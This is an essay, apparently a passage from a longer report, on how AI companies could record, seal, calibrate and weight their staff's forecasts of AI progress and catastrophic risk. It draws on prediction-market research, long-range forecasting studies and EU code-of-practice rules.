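The forecast should be a full distribution, including the chance that the event never happens. The developer should record both the independent estimate and the revised one, with the date of each and the reason for any change. Before the discussion, forecasters should list their sources and how they came across each one ("METR's chart, from a podcast"), so that the organiser can see when several people are relying on the same source. If the organiser wants to use methods that require predictions of other people's answers, the form can include a separate line for them.

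The record should include the dates and amount of each forecaster's model access. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026, so "uses internal models" could have meant something quite different in August and in October. Access to unreleased models can change a forecast. Mowshowitz thought that people who looked only at public models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, but the unreleased models' scores rule that out.

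Staff also state their job and financial interests on the form. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that outside evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. A company can hardly ask its own staff to hold none, but it can record who has shares or options and roughly how much these matter to each person.

Finally, the developer should record who ran the survey, who asked for it, and every later contact with the forecaster, including the wording of the question and the reply. This log would show whether the organisers questioned only the worrying answers, as they did in the Opus 4.6 survey. They could avoid this by contacting every forecaster or a random selection.

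### A completed entry

Here is an invented entry for Carla, one of the software testers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecaster | Code 4417 |
| Question | In which month will AI systems first close at least 90% of the test tickets the company opens that month, with no human working on them? |
| Resolution criteria | An outside evaluator reads the company's ticket log six weeks after the month ends. A ticket that a person approves doesn't count. Allow for any slowdown in AI development. |
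| Independent estimate, 5 October 2026 | 10% by March 2028, 50% by June 2030, 90% by December 2040; 4% never |
| Sources, 5 October | Own trial of an AI agent on 40 payment tickets; September ticket log; METR's chart, from a newsletter |
| Revised estimate, 7 October 2026 | 10% by December 2027, 50% by December 2029, 90% by December 2040; 4% never |
| Reason for change | A colleague showed that the agent closes most payment tickets once it can see the bank's error codes |
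| Role | Software tester, six years |
| Model access | Released models daily since 2025; one unreleased model for nine days |
| Financial interest | Share options worth between three and twelve months' pay |
| Who ran the survey | An outside evaluator, at the request of the head of engineering, who sees only grouped results |
| Follow-up, 9 October | The evaluator asked all ten testers which tickets they had counted. Reply: "The ones our team opens." |
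| Correction, 12 October 2026 | Had left out tickets that software opens automatically. Now 10% by September 2027, 50% by March 2029, 90% by December 2040; 4% never |

Carla's correction has its own line, and the earlier estimates remain in the record. A reader can see that the discussion moved her median date by six months and that correcting her misreading moved it by another nine. If the company had kept only "March 2029", the reader could not see either change.

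A correction should only fix a mistake, such as a typing error or a misread question. If Carla changes her mind in the spring because of a new model, she makes a new forecast with a new date. Otherwise people could "correct" their bad forecasts as the deadline approached.

Anthropic has recorded changes to its plans in two ways in the change log of its Frontier Safety Roadmap. On 5 May 2026 it moved the target date for the first phase of its "moonshot" research projects from 15 May to 30 September. It listed both dates in the log and explained that it had moved resources to another goal. On the same day it removed a goal about data retention from the page and explained why, but readers of the page can no longer see what the goal was. Keeping the original visible, as Anthropic did with the target date, is better for forecasts. METR went further with its review of the Opus 4.6 risk report.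 When it expected Anthropic to revise the report, it published an updated review beside the original, listed the differences in an appendix, and recommended that people read the original.

### Names

Anonymous forms protect a tester who disagrees with the head of engineering, but they also prevent anyone from connecting her forecasts over time to measure her calibration. The usual compromise is to give each person a permanent code and let a third party hold the list that links codes to names. The company can then track each forecaster's record without learning who they are.

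Codes don't hide people's identities well in small groups. If only one tester has used the unreleased model, the whole team will recognise her entry. Six kinds of job, three levels of model access and four bands of shareholding make 72 combinations. Anthropic's 1,334 respondents would average about 19 per combination, but they would be spread unevenly, and some combinations would probably contain only one person. The third party should therefore merge any group smaller than about ten before the company sees it, and reword any reasons that would identify their author.

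The outside evaluators now starting work inside AI companies could record staff forecasts. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, an Italian news report, puts the team at six people. Anthropic can't forbid them to publish, which it could do with the Opus 4.6 review, but it can ask them to redact information in a few categories fixed in advance. The evaluators don't see user data, legal data or details of model architecture, but staff forecasts don't obviously belong to any of those.

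Each candidate is open to criticism. According to The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture directly for similar work. METR uses its own funding, but critics such as the former White House adviser David Sacks point to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with AI companies and take no payment that depends on their findings. A company could rely less on any one evaluator by giving the forecasters' names to one organisation and their forecasts to another.

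### Sealed forecasts

Some forecasts are too sensitive to publish when staff make them, but the company can seal them and publish them later. It adds a long random string to the forecast file and runs the result through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code. Changing one digit of the forecast produces a completely different code, and working back from the code to the file is impractical. The company publishes the code now and the file in 2029. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and confirm that nobody has altered the forecast.

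The random string matters because a forecast has few possible values. Without the string, outsiders who knew the rest of the file could try all 101 whole-number percentages and see which one matched the code.

A company that seals its forecasts could seal ten, each predicting a different date, and open only the one that turned out right. To prevent this, it should number its sealed forecasts, announce how many there are, and name the day it will open them all. A third party should also keep copies, in case the company loses the files or refuses to open them.

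A forecast that stays sealed until 2029 can't help a regulator who has to decide in 2027. The company can publish the spread of answers straight away and seal only the individual records.

### How often to ask

Frequent questions show more clearly how opinion changes, but people who answer too many may give them as little thought as Anthropic's staff gave the Slack polls. A company could put ten questions to a panel of 200 staff each quarter and ask everyone else once a year. It should choose the panel at random instead of asking for volunteers, and keep the same people long enough for some of their forecasts to resolve. If the wording also stays the same, a change in the answers is more likely to reflect a change of mind.

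### What to publish

Outsiders need to see how far the staff disagreed and whether the organisers' questions changed the result. Suppose the company also asks its ten testers for the chance that AI will reach the ticket target by the end of 2028. It could publish this, without codes or job titles:

| | Before follow-up | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a probability | 8 | 8 |
| Said they had no view | 1 | 1 |
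| Did not reply | 1 | 1 |
| All answers (%) | 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 80, 90 | 5, 10, 20, 40, 40, 45, 60, 90 |
| Median | 35% | 40% |
| Mean | 42% | 39% |

Carla corrected her answer from 30% to 45%. Another tester, who had been counting tickets that a person approves, lowered theirs from 80% to 40%. The follow-up raised the median and lowered the mean, so a company that published only one of these figures could report either a rise or a fall.

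The developer should record the reasons for the highest and lowest forecasts, in a line each. The tester at 5% might explain that the company's bank requires a person to sign off every payment test, and that these tests make up a fifth of all tickets. If that is true, better AI won't be enough to reach the target until the bank changes its rule. A director would want to know this even though only one person mentioned it.

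When the company has to withhold a reason, it can say so. METR did this in its November assessment of Anthropic, which includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. The company could write, for example, "two reasons withheld because they describe an unreleased training method", and readers would at least know something was missing.

### What the rules require now

The EU's code of practice already calls for forecasts from AI companies. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), applies to developers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign it generally divide each serious risk into tiers, defined by what a model can do, and must estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds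 the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate may be a time range or a probability distribution, and the company must support it with "justifications, including underlying assumptions and uncertainties".

This wording permits a distribution without requiring one, so a company could plausibly comply by writing "around mid-2028" and adding a paragraph about its assumptions. The company doesn't have to say who made the estimate, whether they answered separately or how much they disagreed. It may also draw on surveys and forecasts it produces with other developers. Pooling could reduce the effect of one company's optimism, but it could also make five companies' estimates depend on one survey.

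Other provisions are more helpful. Companies must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework, including the estimates, and of every update, within five business days of confirming each one. Each update needs a date, a version number and an explanation of what changed and why. The AI Office could compare the versions and see which estimates had slipped, even if the public never sees them.

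The code also requires a safety margin that accounts for weaknesses in a company's risk assessments. Samwald and colleagues give the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one example. A company can't know how accurate its past forecasts were unless it has kept them, which is a good reason to keep more detailed records than the timeline provision requires.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concentrates on finished reports, with sections on risk reports, redactions and external review. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that an independent reviewer must examine a report if the company has redacted it significantly and the model is "highly capable", which is a very high threshold. A reviewer who reads "staff think this is unlikely" can't tell whether sixteen people reached that view separately, so the reviewer should also receive the individual records.

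### Cost, leaks and legal exposure

The cost is modest. If 200 people each spend an hour a quarter on their forecasts and the discussion, that takes 800 hours a year, or $400,000 at a generous $500 an hour, before paying the organisers. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in its partnership with Accenture, or about 500 times as much each year. Some of the forecasts already exist. According to the translation on uncutnews.ch, the internal data Anthropic showed METR included forecasts of how future models would score. The company only has to keep these forecasts, which will resolve sooner than any question about 2030.

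Leaks are a more serious worry, because a written reason can reveal a training method to competitors. A probability reveals much less, although competitors would notice if a company's staff suddenly moved their median date from 2031 to 2028. The company could show the evaluators both the numbers and the reasons immediately, publish the numbers after six months, and keep the reasons sealed for longer.

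Legal exposure is harder to deal with. Suppose a company tells investors that a product will arrive in 2027, while its engineers have recorded a 20% chance of that. A lawyer for disappointed shareholders would use those records against the company. American law gives companies some protection when their forward-looking statements turn out wrong, but not for statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Anthropic was preparing in November 2026 for what could be the biggest such offering ever, KSL reported. Sealing the records wouldn't keep them from a court, which could also order the third party to hand over its list of names. A cautious lawyer may advise the company not to ask its staff for forecasts at all.

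That advice also keeps the directors ignorant, and staff will probably express the same doubts in emails that a court can read. A company can reduce the risk by showing the grouped results to the people who write its statements to investors. Lawmakers could also help by treating staff forecasts the way the European code treats companies' reports. Companies that sign the code agree that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and that what they tell the AI Office about future developments may change. The code is voluntary, though, and doesn't bind American courts.

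Future laws could also give staff a reason to distort their forecasts. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human help. If a staff forecast could trigger such a limit, anyone who wanted to avoid it might give a later date than they actually expect. Regulators could instead tie the limit to models' measured capabilities and use the forecasts to decide when to start measuring more often.

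## How should staff forecasts be calibrated and weighted?

A company that keeps such records can find out how its staff's forecasts tend to be wrong and correct for it. It then has to decide how much weight to give the corrected forecasts relative to outsiders' forecasts.

### Seed questions for staff

Nobody can score a forecast about 2036 yet, so the company needs seed questions that resolve within months. It could ask what the next model will score on a named benchmark, when a training run will finish, or how many hours a set of 50 tasks will take with AI. Somebody would have to time the tasks to answer the last question. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 59% of Anthropic's staff say a task takes them a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. Anthropic could check a sample of those answers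 by timing the work.

A company can ask such questions regularly, as Google did with its internal markets. Cowgill and colleagues report that Google opened 25 to 30 markets a quarter, all designed to resolve by the quarter's end. The markets covered more than 60% of the company's main quarterly goals and left out projects that were too secret. An AI developer has more secrets, but it can limit questions about an unreleased model to people who already have access.

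Traders in the markets were also too optimistic about Google, by enough to be worth correcting. In markets with two possible outcomes, they priced the one that was better for Google at 46% on average, but it happened only about 20% of the time, weighted by trades.

### Shifting and stretching

The usual correction works on log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)):

corrected log-odds = a × (stated log-odds) + b

The number b shifts every forecast in the same direction, which helps when a group is too optimistic or too pessimistic. The number a moves forecasts away from 50% if it is above 1, which helps when people hedge, and towards 50% if it is below 1, which helps when people are overconfident. Peker and Wilkening note that earlier researchers improved the calibration of combined geopolitical forecasts with a version without b.

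Suppose staff gave an 80% chance to each of 30 milestones and 20 of them happened. An 80% forecast means odds of four to one, but the results suggest two to one. The company could halve the odds (a = 1, b = −0.69) or take their square root (a = 0.5, b = 0). Both adjustments turn 80% into 67%, but they change other forecasts very differently.

| Stated forecast | Odds halved, for optimists | Square root of odds, for the overconfident |
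|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 75% |
| 80% | 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 20% | 11% | 33% |

The organiser needs some low forecasts to tell whether to correct for optimism or overconfidence. Staff are optimistic if events they put at 20% happen 11% of the time, and overconfident if those events happen 33% of the time. The organiser should also phrase every question so that "yes" means faster progress, because an optimist's forecasts will be too low, rather than too high, when the question asks whether a project will be late.

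Thirty milestones is a small sample. A perfectly calibrated group would do at least this badly about 6% of the time, and more often if one late training run delayed several milestones together. Asking 200 people the same 40 questions doesn't produce 8,000 independent tests. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a study of AI forecasters, tests its correction by leaving out one forecast at a time, and cautions that the results may look too good because other forecasts on the same question stay in the data. A company testing a correction should leave out whole questions instead.

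An organisation shouldn't use someone else's multiplier to make its staff's average forecast more extreme. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) multiplied the log-odds of AI models' forecasts by a fixed 1.73, and their Brier score got 1.7% worse. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) used the same kind of correction on another AI system and improved its score. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) finds that making an average more extreme is likely to help when even the best-informed forecaster knows much less than the whole group does. That condition is less likely to hold among colleagues, because they share much of their evidence.

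A single correction may not suit every subject. The optimism at Google appeared only in markets on company news and performance, such as whether a project would finish on time, and not in markets on product demand or outside events. Staff at an AI developer might likewise be too optimistic about their own deadlines but too pessimistic about industry benchmarks, in which case a single correction would make one set of forecasts worse. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* adds a separate correction for each source of questions and keeps these corrections small unless the data clearly support larger ones.

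Corrections also go out of date. Google's biases shrank over two and a half years, and Todd says he had corrected two mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. A correction based on his earlier forecasts would push his later ones too far. The company should recalculate its corrections regularly and ask staff to keep reporting what they believe. If a tester lowers her forecast because she has seen her scores, and the organiser then lowers it again, they have corrected the same bias twice.

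### From three months to ten years

An engineer may predict the next model's score well because she knows how much computing power went into it, but that knowledge won't help her much with forecasts for 2036.

Researchers know little about whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project looked only one to six months ahead. Its author searched for older long-range forecasts to score and found that many were too vague. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and as far as the author could tell, the organisers of even the best-known studies never checked whether the forecasts were right.

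The best direct evidence comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, they asked specialists and well-educated generalists which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked which countries' borders would change. They scored the last answers in 2022.

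On questions about nuclear weapons, the specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and the others 0.057, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1. Expertise gave no advantage on questions about borders, where the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092. Errors grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast on the border questions. Specialist knowledge can evidently remain useful for 25 years on some subjects, and accuracy may last longest on the subjects where such knowledge helps in the short range.

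This evidence is weak support for trusting AI staff about the 2030s. Only four nuclear specialists took part in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues say they gave forecasters easy questions in a placid period, and they deliberately chose things that change slowly, unlike AI. The 2022 tournament didn't settle the matter either, because nobody knows yet whose views on risks by 2100 are right.

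Rethink Priorities notes that a company that started scoring ten-year forecasts now would learn nothing from them for ten years. Even hundreds of such forecasts might share one large error, as many forecasts made in 2015 presumably did because of the pandemic.

In the meantime, the company can check whether each person's short- and long-range answers fit together. A steady 10% chance each year adds up to 65% over ten years:

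1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ = 0.65

Most people in the study by Tetlock and colleagues raised their forecasts too little as the period lengthened. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula, which assumes a constant yearly chance, and they were also more accurate. If a tester gives 10% for next year and 15% for the next decade, the organiser should ask why. The tester may have a good answer, because the yearly chance can change.

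Until better evidence exists, the company should report a ten-year forecast both as staff gave it and with the correction learned from three-month questions. It could report that staff say 80%, and that the corrected figure would be 67% if they are as overoptimistic about 2036 as they are about next quarter.

### Do staff deserve extra weight?

Some people would give staff forecasts more weight because staff have access to unreleased models. Seeing the next model may provide most of the information needed to answer a question about the next six months. But the advantage shrinks once the company releases the model and outsiders can test it. A few months of early access matters little for a forecast about 2036, unless staff have also learned something about the trend.

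Staff also know the company's plans. For six quarters in a row, Google missed its goal of hiring a certain senior executive, while traders in its internal market bet heavily against the goal. A manager joked to the whole company about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". The traders had known, or at least suspected, something that the official plan left out.

Working closely on a project didn't make traders more accurate, though. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that members of a project's team and their friends made about 10% of the trades, tended to be optimistic and made no reliable profit. Long-serving engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and more profitable. If this holds at an AI developer, the best person to ask about a training run may be an experienced engineer from another team.

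The third argument, that insiders have the better recent record, is weak. Their published record comes mainly from company leaders, and most of the recent AI questions depended on a single speed-up. In the 2022 tournament, which covered several subjects, the Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between its most and least accurate groups of participants, which is too small to justify very different weights.

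The best-supported argument for giving staff less weight is that they share errors. In Google's markets, a colleague's bet on an outcome made a trader sitting ten feet away 12% to 20% more likely to take the same side. There is also some evidence of selection bias, since newly hired staff were more optimistic. But staff with longer service were better calibrated, so this bias may fade if staff learn how their forecasts turned out.

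The evidence on financial interest is harder to interpret. The optimism bias was 4.4 percentage points larger after a day on which Google's shares rose 2% more than usual, but the effect faded within about a day. Traders who owned shares still owned them when it faded, so good mood explains the pattern better than a lasting wish to talk up the company. An AI company's staff may have far more at stake, and Google's figures can't show how they would behave.

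Staff can also change the outcomes they forecast. The manager who joked about brown-nosing also said that Google had looked into the problem and adjusted its plans, and the company made the hire the next quarter. A trader who bet against the hire again would have lost money, perhaps because managers had noticed the earlier bets. Some seed questions should therefore be about things staff can't influence, such as another company's next model, so that the organiser can tell forecasting skill from efforts to bring about the outcome.

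### A thousand staff and fifty outsiders

Suppose 1,000 staff give an event an 80% chance on average, and 50 outsiders give it 40%. The combined forecast is 78% if every person counts equally and 60% if each group does.

If each person counts equally, the company could raise the forecast by polling another thousand staff, even if they know nothing new. Counting each group equally instead makes the result depend on how the organiser draws the groups. For example, splitting the outsiders into economists and computer scientists would lower the forecast to 53%, even though nobody had changed their mind.

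The organiser should first estimate how strongly forecasters' errors are correlated. The organiser can then use the formula for the effective number of forecasters to convert each group into an equivalent number of independent people, and weight the groups in proportion to those numbers. This method treats each forecast as a noisy estimate of what someone with all the evidence would say.

| Error correlation among staff | Error correlation among outsiders | Staff are worth | Outsiders are worth | Combined forecast |
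|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 78% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 8.5 | 62% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 8.5 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 9.9 | 3.2 | 70% |

The 78% figure is right only if everybody's errors are independent, which is hardly possible in one company. A figure near 60% is reasonable if the two groups are equally skilled and errors are equally correlated within each, because a group's size barely matters beyond a few dozen people.

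The organiser can use seed questions to estimate the correlation between staff members' errors. Once any consistent bias is removed, the correlation in a large group is roughly the squared error of the group's average divided by the squared error of a typical member. If individual staff typically miss a benchmark score by 10 points and their average misses by 6, the correlation is about 0.36. It may be higher on long-range questions, where one surprise can make everyone's forecast wrong.

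Two further adjustments can matter as much. If each staff member's typical error is half an outsider's, the staff's effective number counts four times over, and the 51% in the third row becomes 64%. Bias matters too, and the formula ignores it. If past scores show that the staff's 80% should be 67%, the 62% in the second row falls to 54%. (Errors that staff and outsiders share, perhaps because both rely on METR's chart, will remain whatever the weights.)

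The organiser could also weight individuals' forecasts using Cooke's model, but that is likely to help more with forecasts for next year than for 2050. Tetlock and colleagues found that a method designed to use differences in what people know did best at 5 and 10 years, while a simple average did slightly better at 25. They suggest that disagreement at the longest range may be mostly noise.

### Weights for different questions

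Staff forecasts should get most of the weight on what their own company's models will do in the next year, because staff have the test results and know the schedule, while outsiders have to guess at both. These forecasts still need correcting for optimism about the company's own deadlines, and people outside the project should make some of them. Longer forecasts by staff about their own work are harder to weight. IT之家 reports that the median Anthropic employee expects AI to be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of 2030. Staff know that work better than anyone, but four years is well beyond the range over which a company could have tested their forecasts.

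One company's staff see only part of the evidence about progress across the industry. Engineers at other developers know about their own models, and outside analysts follow chips, spending and public benchmarks. Giving staff and outsiders equal weight is a reasonable start for these forecasts, and polling 50 people at each of four developers would add more than polling another 200 at one. Employees' forecasts about the outside world needn't be biased. The prediction markets at the basic-materials company, which an earlier version of Cowgill and Zitzewitz's paper names as Koch Industries, mostly covered the economy and commodity prices and were well calibrated from the beginning.

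Economic effects depend on customers, managers, courts and unions, and AI engineers have no special evidence about these. Anthropic's staff have watched AI change their own company, but TecnoAndroid questions how well that experience transfers to firms with less flexible structures. NDTV reports that people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and that this link is very similar among Anthropic's staff and American workers. The two groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and staff may have no separate insight into unemployment.

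It makes sense to split a question about AI's economic effects so that staff and labour economists each forecast the part they know about, rather than choose one weight for the staff's views on everything. Suppose staff give an 80% chance that AI will be able to do half of all office work by 2030. Labour economists give a 20% chance of unemployment above 12% if that happens, and 2% if it doesn't. The combined forecast is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2%, or about 16%.

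Forecasting catastrophic risk also requires several kinds of knowledge. Staff know how models behave in tests and how often safeguards fail. Biologists, security specialists and accident researchers know more about what happens after a safeguard fails. None of these groups has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, and a record of correctly predicting that a catastrophe won't happen can be misleading.

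In 1997, the nuclear specialists studied by Tetlock and colleagues gave a 5% chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. No one used them, so the specialists scored better. If they had been used, the specialists would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). The two groups gave almost the same chance of a nuclear war within 100 years, 40% and 42%, so knowing who had scored better would have made little difference to the long-range forecast. For AI catastrophes, the organiser should publish each group's forecast and reasons separately, and combine the forecasts only when a calculation requires a single number.

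### Using a forecast to rule out danger

A company may want to use staff forecasts to decide whether a model is safe enough to release without extra safeguards. Wrongly judging the model safe would do far more harm than wrongly judging it unsafe.

If safeguards cost C and prevent a catastrophe that would cost L, they are worth having whenever its probability is above C/L. Suppose L is 100 times C, so the threshold is 1%. Nine of ten staff put the probability at 0.5% and the tenth puts it at 20%. Using the median forecast of 0.5% would lead to release without the safeguards, while using the mean of 2.45% would lead to adding them.

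The mean is higher than the median because it gives the tenth person's forecast a tenth of the weight. To bring the probability below 1%, the company would have to cut that weight to less than 3%, which means being more than 97% sure that the other nine are right and she is wrong. The median doesn't reflect how high her forecast is, and would still be 0.5% if she had said 90%.

The minority may also have thought of something the others missed. Jackson and colleagues point out that standard risk assessment methods assume engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, which is a poor fit for AI systems that people use for almost anything. If nine people consider the same four routes to disaster, they will give similar low numbers, and a tenth who gives a higher number may have found a fifth route.

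A high estimate with a specific reason should trigger a test of that reason, and the safeguards should stay in place until the test is done. If the tenth person thinks the model can help with a particular step in making a weapon, specialists can try that step. They should also question a few of the people who said 0.5%. The highest forecast shouldn't decide the matter by itself, because among 1,000 staff somebody will always give a high number, perhaps after misreading the question, and the company could never release anything.

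In Tetlock and colleagues' study, when nuclear specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other forecasters. This gives managers who worry about false alarms some reason to take a specialist's warning seriously, though AI failures are harder to list than countries.

The scoring rule should also penalize false reassurance. If a catastrophe happens, the Brier score (on its 0-to-2 scale) gives almost the same penalty to a 1% forecast (1.96) as to a 0.01% forecast (2.00). A logarithmic score, −ln(p), gives them 4.6 and 9.2. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for extreme risks for this reason.

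Even a well-scored forecast shouldn't be enough on its own to rule out danger. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. Touzet and colleagues accept that nobody can yet give strong guarantees for AI models, because developers don't fully understand how the models work. It would be safer to use staff forecasts only to add precautions, such as an extra test, and never to remove them, since developers may be tempted to treat a low forecast as a substitute for a guarantee.
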